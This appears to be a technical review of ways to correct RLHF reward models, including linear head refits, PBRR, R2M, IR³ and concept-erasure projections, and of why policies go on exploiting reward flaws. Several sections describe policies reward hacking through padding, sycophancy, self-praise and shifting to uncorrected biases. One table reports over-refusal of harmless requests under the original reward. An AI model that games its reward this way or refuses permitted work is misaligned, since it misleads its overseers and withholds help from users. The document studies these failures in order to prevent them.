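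Write pᵢ for σ((w + u) · dᵢ), the probability that the new head gives to the annotator's choice. The matrix of second derivatives is

(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

The sum never contributes negative curvature, and the penalty adds curvature λ in every direction. The loss is therefore strictly convex and has a single minimum, which gradient descent with small enough steps reaches from any starting point. This is not guaranteed when retraining the whole network.

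The penalty also ensures that a minimum exists. An embedding has thousands of coordinates, so some head will usually rank a few hundred pairs perfectly. Without the penalty, scaling up that head would always lower the loss further.

Starting from u = 0, the first gradient step goes in the direction

(1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ

This is a weighted mean of the chosen-minus-rejected differences. A pair has a weight of 0.95 if the current head scores the chosen response three points too low, 0.5 if the two responses tie, and 0.05 if the chosen response already leads by three points. Suppose an annotator ranks the three responses in the running example as C, then A, then B:

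| Pair | Difference, d | Lead under the head (1, 0.5) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | (0.6, −1.4) | −0.1 | 0.52 |
| C over B | (0.4, −0.4) | +0.2 | 0.45 |
| C over A | (−0.2, 1.0) | +0.3 | 0.43 |

The weighted mean is (0.14, −0.16). Adding it to the head gives (1.14, 0.34), which scores C at 1.25, A at 1.14 and B at 0.93. This single step corrects the order without anyone having to identify padding as the problem or supply examples of it.

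If all the weights were equal, the step would point from the mean rejected embedding to the mean chosen one, which is the difference of means that Fein and colleagues project out, with the sign reversed. HARVE selects only the pairs the head ranks wrongly, in effect giving them a weight of one and the rest zero. A logistic fit uses graded weights and recalculates them after each step, so a pair counts for less once the new head ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The fit also determines the size of the correction, which projection leaves to the developer. But a pair the annotator mislabelled can look just like one the head gets badly wrong, and it gets the same large weight.

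At the minimum, λu equals the weighted mean of the differences, with the weights calculated for the new head. The correction is therefore a combination of the differences in the new pairs, so it can change the weight on padding only if some of those pairs differ in padding.

### Repeating the fit during training

As the policy changes, the developer needs new pairs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual loop: sample two answers from the current policy, obtain a preference between them, add it to all the earlier ones, refit the reward, and update the policy. The book's guarantees for VPO, a method that works this way, assume linear function approximation. For a frozen embedding, this means some linear head would have to reproduce people's preferences over whatever the policy might write.

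*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model's backbone and head together from new choices while the policy trains, so the embedding is not frozen. For its standard RLHF algorithms, replacing the linear head with a small nonlinear network brought no improvement. A linear head may therefore be enough when the embedding can adapt to it, but this result is little evidence that one is enough on a frozen embedding.

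### Preference-based reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a learned correction over several rounds of feedback. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), starts with a reward function that a person wrote by hand and adds a correction g. It applies to agents that act in an environment, so people compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. With g(τ) for the total correction to trajectory τ, the loss has three parts:

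- **Preference loss:** the Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward, over all pairs.
- **Agreement penalty:** λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the original reward ranks as the annotator does.
- **Disagreement penalty:** λ₂ times the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory in each of the other pairs.

The agreement penalty discourages changes where the original reward already works. The disagreement penalty determines how the correction fixes a mistake. Suppose the original reward gives 5 to a bad trajectory and 3 to a better one. The correction could fix the order by adding more than 2 to the better trajectory's reward or subtracting more than 2 from the bad one's. The disagreement penalty applies only to the addition, so the fitted correction mostly subtracts.

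In one test environment, a robot has to water tomatoes in a small grid, but the hand-written reward also gives it credit for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy, which supplies the comparison trajectories, waters only three tomatoes, yet annotators prefer its trajectories to standing at the sprinkler. With the preference loss alone, the correction raised the reward for the squares that the reference policy visits, so the next policy went to those squares and ignored the other tomatoes. With the penalties, the correction mainly lowered the reward for the sprinkler, and the original reward for watering the remaining tomatoes could then guide the policy.

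A developer could add both penalties when fitting a head. If the correction to a response is u · e, its square is quadratic in u, so the loss stays convex. For the pair in which A = (1, 0) beats B, the disagreement penalty is proportional to the square of A's correction, which depends only on the change in the content weight. The fit would therefore correct this pair by lowering the padding weight and leave the content weight almost unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this version.

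### How PBRR gathers preferences, and how well it works

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward, samples k trajectories from it and k from the reference policy, and obtains a preference for each pair with one trajectory from each policy. It then refits the correction to all the preferences collected so far. Both penalties shrink as the number of agreeing pairs grows, so the data gradually outweigh a strong initial assumption about the original reward.

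The tomato grid and a traffic simulator used k = 19, or 361 preferences per round. An insulin treatment simulator used 1,521, and a pandemic lockdown simulator used 6,241. These preferences involve far fewer distinct trajectories. For example, 361 preferences compare only 38 trajectories. A Bradley-Terry model generated the labels from the true reward, without human annotators.

After two rounds, PBRR did better than every alternative in three of the four environments and matched the best one in traffic control. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning an additive correction with the preference loss alone. Across nine random seeds, PBRR's lead over all the alternatives was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic control. Its final policies also outperformed the reference policies, and PBRR worked about as well with a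 randomly initialised reference policy.

The reference policy can still limit learning. Once the trained policy reliably beats it, annotators prefer the trained policy's trajectories, just as the corrected reward predicts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct an example in which learning stops at this point even though a better action exists. Using half of each round's labels to compare trajectories from the same policy made early results worse in the tomato and pandemic environments, but eventually improved results in the pandemic one. This trade-off would matter for language models, because GRPO depends on reward differences between responses from the same policy.

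PBRR also needs a reasonably informative initial reward. It failed to recover good behaviour in the tomato grid when the initial reward was a random network. In the insulin simulator, training a policy for much longer on the repaired reward made patients' outcomes worse, so the correction had not removed every error that a policy could exploit.

These results suggest that correcting a reward can take fewer labels than learning one from scratch, but they are only indirect evidence for correcting a reward head. PBRR's correction is a separate neural network with three or five hidden layers that takes states and actions directly as input. It can therefore learn features that the original reward lacks, whereas fitting a head can only reweight the features in a frozen embedding. All four environments are also control tasks, and none involves text.

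### R2M: adding the policy's hidden states

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, keeps the reward model's language-model backbone frozen but gives the final layers new input. For each response, a cross-attention module combines the reward model's embedding e with the policy's own hidden states for every token. Its output is a second vector, ê, and the reward head scores a mixture:

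ω e + (1 − ω) ê

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, so the original embedding always gets more than half the weight. After each policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the head. R2M does more than correct w, because the same response can get a different score once the policy's hidden states have changed.

R2M needs no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the response with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. The loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs with a term that spreads out the rewards within each group, because the responses become more alike late in training.

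There is some evidence that the hidden states contain information useful for telling hacked responses from normal ones. The researchers sorted responses to 100 prompts into these two groups by hand. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.67 among hacked responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but 0.45 between the two groups.

For dialogue, the table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For summarisation, it shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the reference. All rows after the first use GRPO.

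| Win rate (%) | Dialogue, Qwen 3B | Dialogue, Llama 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Frozen reward model | 22.7 | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| Reward model retrained beforehand | 22.9 | 31.5 | 66.3 |
| Head-only updates | 23.5 | 32.0 | 67.0 |
| R2M without training its new parts | 17.4 | 25.6 | 51.1 |
| R2M | 25.8 | 35.6 | 81.0 |

R2M gained 3 to 6 points over the frozen reward model, and the results with another algorithm, RLOO, were similar. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate under RLOO from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% for the frozen reward model, so the content of the hidden states evidently matters. The results have no error bars, so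 the smaller differences are hard to judge.

The paper also proves a tighter upper bound on reward error for R2M than for the ordinary reward model. The proof assigns the ordinary model a worst-case error because it lacks the hidden states, so it doesn't establish that R2M's actual error is smaller.

### What the head-only result implies

Updating only the head raised dialogue win rates by 0.8 to 2.6 points across the two algorithms but lowered summarisation win rates by about 8 points. The conference slides for *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describe the benefit as "only limited improvements", which doesn't fit the drop in summarisation. These results are not enough to conclude that changing the head cannot keep up with a changing policy.

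But the experiment didn't give the head any new information about preferences. The original reward model's scores determined which responses were labeled best and worst, and the head was then trained to agree with those labels. Every pair had a positive lead w · dᵢ from the start, so the Bradley-Terry part of the loss could only reinforce the head's existing ranking. The paper gives these self-generated labels as the main reason for the small gains.

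The running example shows how this can go wrong. The original head scores C highest and A lowest, so the only training pair is C over A. That pair happens to be correct, but C has a larger padding coordinate than A. One gradient step changes the head from (1, 0.5) to about (0.91, 0.93), and the padded response B then scores slightly above C. A step of the same size using the annotator's ranking of all three responses put B last.

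R2M also labels its own pairs, although its scores take the policy's hidden states into account. If those states don't reveal a flaw that the reward model scores too highly, R2M may still give the flawed response the highest score and label it as chosen.

For the retrained reward model baseline on dialogue, the researchers trained the full network on existing preference pairs for the same prompts before reinforcement learning began. This helped about as little as the head-only updates. Although the labels came from a source other than the reward model, the responses did not come from the changing policy, so neither baseline tests what fresh judgements of the policy's own responses could achieve. A fair test of head corrections would collect such judgements during training, then use the same labels to refit the head in one run and the whole network in another. Neither PBRR's experiments nor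 R2M's include this comparison.

### IR³: rebuilding a reward and removing parts of it

A team may have a trained policy but no access to the reward model behind it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward by comparing the policy's responses before and after RLHF. If training followed the standard objective with a KL penalty and reached its optimum, a response's reward determines how much more likely training made it:

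π_after(y|x) ∝ π_before(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

IR³ trains a new network on sets of five responses to the same prompt, one from the later policy and four from the earlier policy. The network learns to pick out the later policy's response, and a softmax over its rewards gives the probability of each choice. This recovers the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels in the advantage.

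In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the original and reconstructed rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies. A 50% win rate would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

The next step is to divide the reconstructed reward into parts. IR³ uses a sparse autoencoder, as SteerRM does, but applies it to the final embedding. Because the head is linear, the reward is then approximately a weighted sum of the feature activations fᵢ:

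r = Σ ωᵢfᵢ + constant

where ωᵢ is the head's inner product with the decoder vector for feature i. Beigi and colleagues calculate each feature's average contribution on a set of known hacked responses. They flag a feature if its contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual average. For a length bias, they flagged 22 features, which responded to things such as repetition and unnecessary caveats.

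They then fine-tune the policy in one of four ways. The simplest drops the flagged features from the reward. The second subtracts their contribution twice, which penalises them, much like projection with a strength of 2. The third caps their average contribution and automatically adjusts the penalty to stay below the cap. In the fourth, the policy generates 16 responses per prompt and is trained on the one with the highest penalised reward, using ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

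Dropping a feature still differs from projection because the activations are a nonlinear function of the embedding, so no single new head would give the same rewards.

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold reward | Win rate at equal length (%) | Refusals of harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Drop the features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
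| Penalise the features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| Cap the features | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tune on selected responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8 | 11.5 |

Refusals of harmful requests stayed at 90% to 91%, so the drop in unnecessary refusals did not come from a general loss of caution. The highest gold reward among five other remedies was 3.95. That comparison favours IR³, though, because IR³ uses labelled examples of the specific hacking behaviour and most of the alternatives don't. Beigi and colleagues rank selective fine-tuning last of their four methods, but it has the highest win rate at equal length.

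IR³ needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. It also runs only after RLHF has finished. Beigi and colleagues leave its use during training as an open problem.

### Labels, access and computation

| Method | New labels | Access | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head fit | Preferences between the policy's latest responses | The reward model's head and embeddings | One vector, by a convex fit |
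| PBRR | 361 to 6,241 preferences per round, in simulation | The original reward, a reference policy and the environment | A correction network, and a policy in every round |
| R2M | None | The reward model's weights and the policy's hidden states | An attention module and the head, after every policy update |
| IR³ | About 100 to 500 examples of hacking | Samples from before and after RLHF, and the policy's weights | A reward network of about 100 million parameters, a sparse autoencoder, and the policy again |

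The head fit takes by far the least compute. The developer can save each response's embedding when the reward model first scores it, so refitting doesn't require running the large network again. R2M adds little time or memory to ordinary training, but the reward model and the policy have to exchange hidden states if they run on different machines. For IR³ with a 7-billion-parameter policy, Beigi and colleagues estimate 20 to 50 GPU-hours for the three methods that use reinforcement learning and 5 to 10 for selective fine-tuning.

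A team that still has the reward model could skip IR³'s reconstruction and train the sparse autoencoder on the original embeddings. The team then wouldn't need to generate about 50,000 sets of responses, and it would avoid any errors in the reconstructed reward.

Most of the effort in fitting the head goes into collecting human preferences, and neither PBRR nor HARVE gives a reliable estimate of how many would be needed while a language model trains. PBRR's label counts come from simulated annotators in much simpler environments, and HARVE's 157 labelled pairs targeted known faults.

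## Which errors does a directional correction leave in place?

A new head can only reweight what the embedding already contains, so some errors remain whichever direction the developer chooses and however many preferences they collect. A correction can also fail because the direction was badly chosen, or because the policy starts exploiting another, uncorrected flaw.

### Responses that the embedding doesn't separate

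The corrected reward depends only on the embedding, so two responses with the same embedding get equal scores before and after the correction. Suppose two legal answers differ only in whether the case they cite is real, and the network maps both to (1, 0.5). Every head, and any nonlinear function of the embedding, will score them equally.

Exact matches are probably rare, but near matches cause a similar problem. If two embeddings differ by a vector d, a head u can separate their scores by at most |u||d|. With |d| = 0.01, separating them by one point requires a head of length at least 100, about 90 times as long as the head (1, 0.5) in the running example. Such a head would also magnify every other difference along d, including noise. Sycophancy may be an example, since Fein and colleagues found that linear classifiers could barely distinguish agreement with a correct claim from agreement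 with an incorrect one.

### A slope cannot become a curve

A longer answer is often better up to a point and worse beyond it. Suppose three answers differ only in length, with length coordinates of 0, 1 and 2, and the middle one is best. A head with weight a on length adds 0, a and 2a to their scores. The middle answer's score is halfway between the other two, so it can never be higher than both. A correction along this direction only changes a, which can reverse the order or produce a three-way tie.

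A linear head could still express the rule if the network had also computed a second coordinate, such as excess length, with values of 0, 0 and 1 for the three answers. Weights of 1 on length and −2 on excess length would then give scores of 0, 1 and 0. Whether a correction can work therefore depends on what the network computes before the final layer.

Tests for bias can also miss nonlinear relationships. In that example, the correlation between length and reward is zero, although length completely determines the reward. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier method, which penalises the Pearson correlation between the reward and attributes such as length or format. BiasReducer has the same limitation because it also targets only covariance.

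### When the right preference depends on the prompt

Worked steps improve the answer to a maths problem but spoil the answer to a request for a single word. Suppose an extra unit of length moves the embedding by (0, 1) for both kinds of prompt. A head with weight b on that coordinate then changes the reward by b in both cases, so it can't raise the reward for one kind of prompt and lower it for the other.

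A coordinate that records the kind of prompt wouldn't help, because it has the same value for every response to a given prompt and so cancels in the advantage. The head would need a coordinate that combines the kind of prompt with the response's length, such as length multiplied by +1 for maths and by −1 for one-word requests. Otherwise, the developer has to sort the prompts by kind and use a different head for each.

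The difference of means, the usual way of finding a direction, can miss a bias that a single head could fix. Suppose length should not affect the reward, and each extra unit of length moves the embedding by (0, 1) on maths prompts and by (0, −1) on chat prompts. A head with a weight of 0.5 on the second coordinate then overrates long answers to maths prompts and short answers to chat prompts. Setting that weight to zero would fix both errors. But if the data contains equal numbers of maths and chat prompts, the average difference between long and short answers is zero, so the method finds no direction to remove.

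*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Let W and Z be two fair coin flips, and let E be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. E alone carries no information about Z, but E and W together determine Z exactly. If W is the kind of prompt and Z is the flaw, a test that pools all prompts misses the perfect relationship between E and Z that a test within each kind would detect.

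### What concept erasure guarantees

Concept erasure, the idea behind BiasReducer, is also used to hide attributes such as a person's gender from classifiers. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

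In a test of INLP on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing words with male associations from words with female ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network trained on the same projected embeddings still reached 85.0%. The choice of directions also mattered. Ten rounds of INLP cut the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, but removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" cut it only to 80.7%. A developer who estimates a flaw from a few obvious pairs could similarly miss less obvious versions of it.

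*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a group from an embedding better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same mean embedding. Equal means are enough because a linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's mean embedding, and by Jensen's inequality, variation around that mean cannot reduce the average loss. For a yes-or-no attribute, removing one direction, the difference between the two group means, is therefore sufficient. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the embedding less.

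As with BiasReducer, the guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the edit. It also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. *LEACE* conjectures that there is no tractable way to hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier while preserving the rest of the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Recovering an attribute and rewarding it

The neural network's 85.0% accuracy would matter less for a reward model whose last step is a fixed linear head, because the head cannot compute the nonlinear combinations that the network learned. A flaw can therefore still be recoverable from the embedding without the corrected reward favouring it. Recoverability does matter if a nonlinear step follows the edit, as when the edit is to an earlier layer or the reward model has a gating network.

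But even for a linear head, equal means don't guarantee that optimisation will treat the two groups equally. Suppose every plain answer scores 1, while half of the padded answers score 0 and half score 2. The averages are equal, but all the highest scores go to padded answers, so best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning would both favour them. Similarly, He and colleagues point out that when two groups have equal averages, ranking by a linear score can still help to distinguish them.

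The bias can also return if the developer refits the head after the projection. *LEACE* tested this with a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of correct classification from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The equal-means guarantee still applied to the data as a whole, but it doesn't rule out differences between men and women within a profession.

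### Equal averages can penalise good answers

If good answers tend to be longer, a perfect reward model gives long answers higher scores on average. A correction that makes the averages equal therefore introduces an error. Suppose half of all answers are good, 80% of the good ones are long, and 20% of the bad ones are long. A perfect reward model gives 1 to good answers and 0 to bad ones, so long answers average 0.8 and short ones 0.2.

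To equalise the averages while keeping good answers one point above bad ones of the same length, the correction must take 0.6 points from every long answer:

| Answer | Perfect reward | Reward with equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| Good and short | 1 | 1 |
| Good and long | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bad and short | 0 | 0 |
| Bad and long | 0 | −0.6 |

Long and short answers now both average 0.2, but a good long answer scores only 0.4 points higher than a bad short one, instead of 1. He et al. prove more generally that if a yes-or-no attribute is correlated with quality, no linear score can simultaneously have the same average with and without the attribute, distinguish good answers from bad, and give equally good answers the same average score whether or not they have the attribute.

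He and colleagues tested the consequences on 19,237 hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the tube from the embeddings with LEACE made linear classifiers less accurate at diagnosis, yet classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers then changed LEACE to equalise the mean embeddings of images with and without tubes separately within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and tubes were not much easier to detect than with the original LEACE.

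For a reward model, the equivalent is to estimate the direction from answers of equal quality, as Fein and colleagues tried to do by keeping the content fixed within each pair. This avoids confusing the flaw with whatever else good answers have in common, but it doesn't help if the network represents useful length and padding in the same coordinate.

### Detecting a flaw and removing its reward

The best direction for detecting a flaw can be a poor one to project out. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding equals padding plus useful detail, a second equals detail alone, and padding and detail vary independently. The head gives the first coordinate a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0, so it rewards padding and detail equally.

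Subtracting the second coordinate from the first measures padding perfectly, so the ideal detector has direction (1, −1). But adding padding to an answer moves its embedding along (1, 0), which is also the difference between the mean embeddings of padded and plain answers. Projecting out these two directions gives different results, and LEACE gives a third:

| Correction | New weights | Reward per unit of padding | Reward per unit of detail |
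|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Project out the detector, (1, −1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Project out the mean difference, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

Projecting out a perfect detector leaves half the reward for padding in place. Projecting out the mean difference removes all of it, along with the reward for detail. LEACE removes only the reward for padding. In terms of the head, its edit is

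w′ = w − (w · c) S⁻¹c / (cᵀS⁻¹c)

where c is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute, and S is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. This sets w′ · c to zero, as projecting out c does, but S⁻¹ lets the edit use other coordinates to isolate the flaw. Among all linear edits that equalise the means, it changes the embeddings least on average. It works so well here only because the second coordinate records detail separately.

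A detector for an attribute can also pick up quality. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the attribute's features separate the two groups perfectly. Their proof covers max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a quality feature correlates with the attribute among those examples, the classifier can widen its margin by putting some weight on that feature.

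Projecting out a tilted direction can create a new bias. Suppose the head is (1, 0), so it rewards content and ignores padding, and the padding detector's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Full projection changes the head to (0.64, −0.48), which penalises padding, including the useful length in response C.

Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words in a sentence without using the sentence's length, then used INLP to remove length. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points in one setting. After enough rounds of INLP, the classifier was guessing. They recommend applying the correction to a model known not to have the flaw and checking that the model doesn't acquire it.

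These results apply most directly to directions taken from trained classifiers. Fein and colleagues use differences between means, which avoid the margin problem. But a difference between means also reflects quality if the flawed answers are worse, as they are in HARVE's pairs.

### What reward-lens found about attribution

*reward-lens* compares two ways of measuring how much each part of a reward model matters. Each layer of the network has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds a vector to the hidden state. The final hidden vector is the sum of these additions, so taking the head's inner product with each one splits the reward into separate contributions, which the paper calls attribution. To measure causal importance, the library replaces a block's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer, reruns the rest of the network, and records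 the change in reward.

The paper applied both measures to a single-head Skywork model and to ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives through a gating network. Both are 8-billion-parameter reward models based on Llama. Across each model's 64 blocks, the rank correlation between attribution and causal importance averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. So the blocks that seemed to contribute most to the reward were generally not the ones whose replacement changed it most.

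These averages come from only three preference pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. The sample is enough to show that the two measures can disagree badly, but too small to establish a typical correlation.

The explanation is also uncertain. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest attribution, at 5.60, while replacing the first one changed the reward most, by 30.31. The paper reports that late blocks had almost no causal effect and explains this by redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate. But only a rescaling step and the head come after the last block, so no later block can compensate for it. A block may instead contribute about equally to both answers, in which case swapping its outputs would change little. The change of 30.31 is nearly five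 times the average gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers, so replacing the first block may simply have disrupted the network.

The algebra of final-layer corrections still holds despite this result. No later layers can respond to an edit made just before a linear head, so attribution and causal effect are the same there. The result is a reason for caution when editing earlier layers, as SteerRM does, and when using attribution to decide where a flaw originates.

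A final-layer direction also may not represent the concept it is named after. *reward-lens* computed directions for six concepts from contrasting examples. In Skywork, the directions for confidence and hedging both had positive cosines with the reward head (0.261 and 0.245), although the two concepts should be roughly opposite. The direction for agreement had the highest cosine, 0.340, yet the model strongly penalised sycophantic answers in a separate test with two pairs. That test is tiny, but a developer who projected out the "agreement" direction because of its high cosine might be removing something else.

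Adding these directions to Skywork's hidden state changed the reward almost linearly, and the paper presents this as strong evidence that the concepts are linear. But the slopes were all about 2.9 times the cosines, which is what a linear head would produce for any direction, meaningful or not. Rewriting answers is a better test because the change in reward from padding an answer, w · (e(padded) − e(plain)), includes every coordinate that the rewriting affects.

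### The directions that remain

If a developer corrects five directions in an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the head is unchanged on the other 4,091 dimensions, so any errors there remain. Even removing the direction most closely aligned with the head may change little. If the cosine between the two is 0.340, as for agreement in Skywork, the edited head keeps √(1 − 0.340²), or 94%, of its length. Much of what is left should be legitimate preference for better answers, so the 94% doesn't measure the remaining error.

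Correcting one flaw can also make another worse. If a second flaw lies along a unit vector q, projecting out p changes the head's weight on it by

−α(w · p)(p · q)

With α = 1, w · p = 0.5 and p · q = −0.4, the reward per unit of the second flaw rises by 0.2, because the original reward for p had partly cancelled the reward for q.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) reports similar side effects from attempts to reduce stereotypes in ten language models. Two of the four techniques tested project a single bias direction out of the hidden states, either in the second-to-last layer or in the last five layers. Reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often increased others, such as racial or religious bias. These were language models rather than reward models, and nonlinear steps followed the edits, so overlap between directions may not be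 the only cause.

### Does the policy find new exploits?

Optimising a policy amplifies even rare reward errors, because the ideal policy under the KL penalty weights each response's original probability by exp(r/β). *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small average error on the original policy's responses therefore doesn't guarantee a good optimised policy.

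Suppose a reward model overrates two kinds of bad response, each of which makes up 0.1% of the original policy's output. The first gets 7 points too many, the second gets 6, and all other responses have the same reward. With β = 1, the ideal policy changes as follows when a correction removes the first error:

| Share of responses (%) | Original policy | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the corrected reward |
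|---|---|---|---|
| First flaw | 0.1 | 43.9 | 0.1 |
| Second flaw | 0.1 | 16.1 | 28.8 |
| Neither | 99.8 | 40.0 | 71.2 |

The correction cuts bad responses from 60% of the output to 29%, but the second flaw becomes nearly twice as common, even though its reward has not changed. Lamparth calls this kind of shift "reward bias substitution". He argues that misleading features often correlate with one another, so suppressing one pushes the policy toward the others.

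The policy doesn't exploit every remaining error. If a flaw appeared in only one in a million original responses, the same 7-point bonus would raise its share to about 0.1%, and a policy might never sample it during a real training run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added biases to the reward to see which ones a policy would exploit. The policy learned to exploit biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both datasets tested. It did not exploit a bias towards a certain tone on one dataset, or a bias towards a certain format on the other. The paper suggests that the tone and the format were too rare for the policy to discover in the available training time.

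The clearest evidence of new exploits comes from retraining a reward model, not from correcting it along a direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) turned behaviours that a policy had exploited into about 15,000 new preference pairs, then trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. The new model's average accuracy was similar to the old one's. As a policy trained against the new model, its reward kept rising while its scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first rose and then fell. Most of the exploits found in this round were different from the earlier ones. Since retraining the whole network on known exploits did not prevent new ones, there is little reason to expect a fixed edit to the head to do so.

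BiasReducer's experiments are closer to a direct test. Two small policies trained on an edited reward kept their answers near the original length without a loss in judged quality, which is encouraging evidence that the edit works on the targeted bias. But an overall quality rating doesn't show whether the policies began to exploit some other feature. *reward-lens* lists reinforcement learning with an edited head as an experiment still to do.

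### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would start with one frozen reward model and a known flaw, then train policies on four versions of the reward:

- the original head
- a head with the flaw's direction removed
- a head with an equally large change along a random direction
- a head refitted to new preferences in every round

The researchers would have to rescale the rewards to the same spread, or the same β would penalise some policies more heavily than others. They would then compare the policies at equal KL divergence, over several random seeds, using human judges or a gold model unrelated to the reward model.

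Because the head is linear, researchers can trace a policy's reward to directions in the embedding space. The gain in average reward during training is w′ · (ē_after − ē_before), where ē_before and ē_after are the policy's mean embeddings before and after training. Researchers could split this gain into separate directions and have the judges rate responses that score highly along each one. A direction would be evidence of a new exploit if it contributed more of the gain under the corrected reward than under the original, while the judges saw no improvement.

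Lamparth recommends testing a correction with at least two reference policies, under best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. He thinks accuracy on fixed pairs isn't enough because a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce the same scores.

### What moving corrections can and cannot fix

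AdvPO and repeated refitting of the head can both respond to new exploits, because they use the policy's latest responses.

Changing the head's weights during training can produce something like a curved reward over time. Suppose the best length is 1, and the developer keeps the weight on length equal to 1 minus the policy's average length. When the average is 0.4, the weight is +0.6 and the policy writes longer responses. When the average is 1.5, the weight is −0.5 and the policy writes shorter ones. The average length therefore moves towards 1.

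But the weight is the same for every response in a batch. If the target length is 1, and half the answers have a length of 0 and half have a length of 2, the average is on target and the weight is zero, so the correction doesn't push either group towards the right length. Errors can also cancel across prompts. A policy that writes too little for maths problems and too much for one-word requests can still have the right average length.

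Correcting several directions at once solves these problems only if the embedding contains suitable coordinates, such as one for excess length or one that combines length with the kind of prompt. SignCert-PO isn't limited to a single head, but it also relies on the reward model's embeddings. If a real citation and an invented one have the same embedding, a developer who wants to separate them has to retrain the network, check the citation with another tool, or give the reward model extra input, as R2M does with the policy's hidden states.

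## How do these corrections relate to ensembles and conservative objectives?

An ensemble is a set of reward models, or of heads on one network, that all score the same response. If their scores differ widely, some must be wrong, so a developer can treat the reward as uncertain and lower it. AdvPO and SignCert-PO also lower rewards that would change under other plausible heads, but they calculate the effect of those heads without training them.

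### Several heads on one network

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on one network and use the lowest of the three scores:

r(x, y) = min(w₁ · e, w₂ · e, w₃ · e)

They trained a policy on general instructions. The policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters each, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three heads largely prevented the fall and, averaged over three seeds, reached a gold reward similar to that of an ensemble of three complete reward models. The heads also took less training, because the shared network made one pass over the preference data and each complete model made three.

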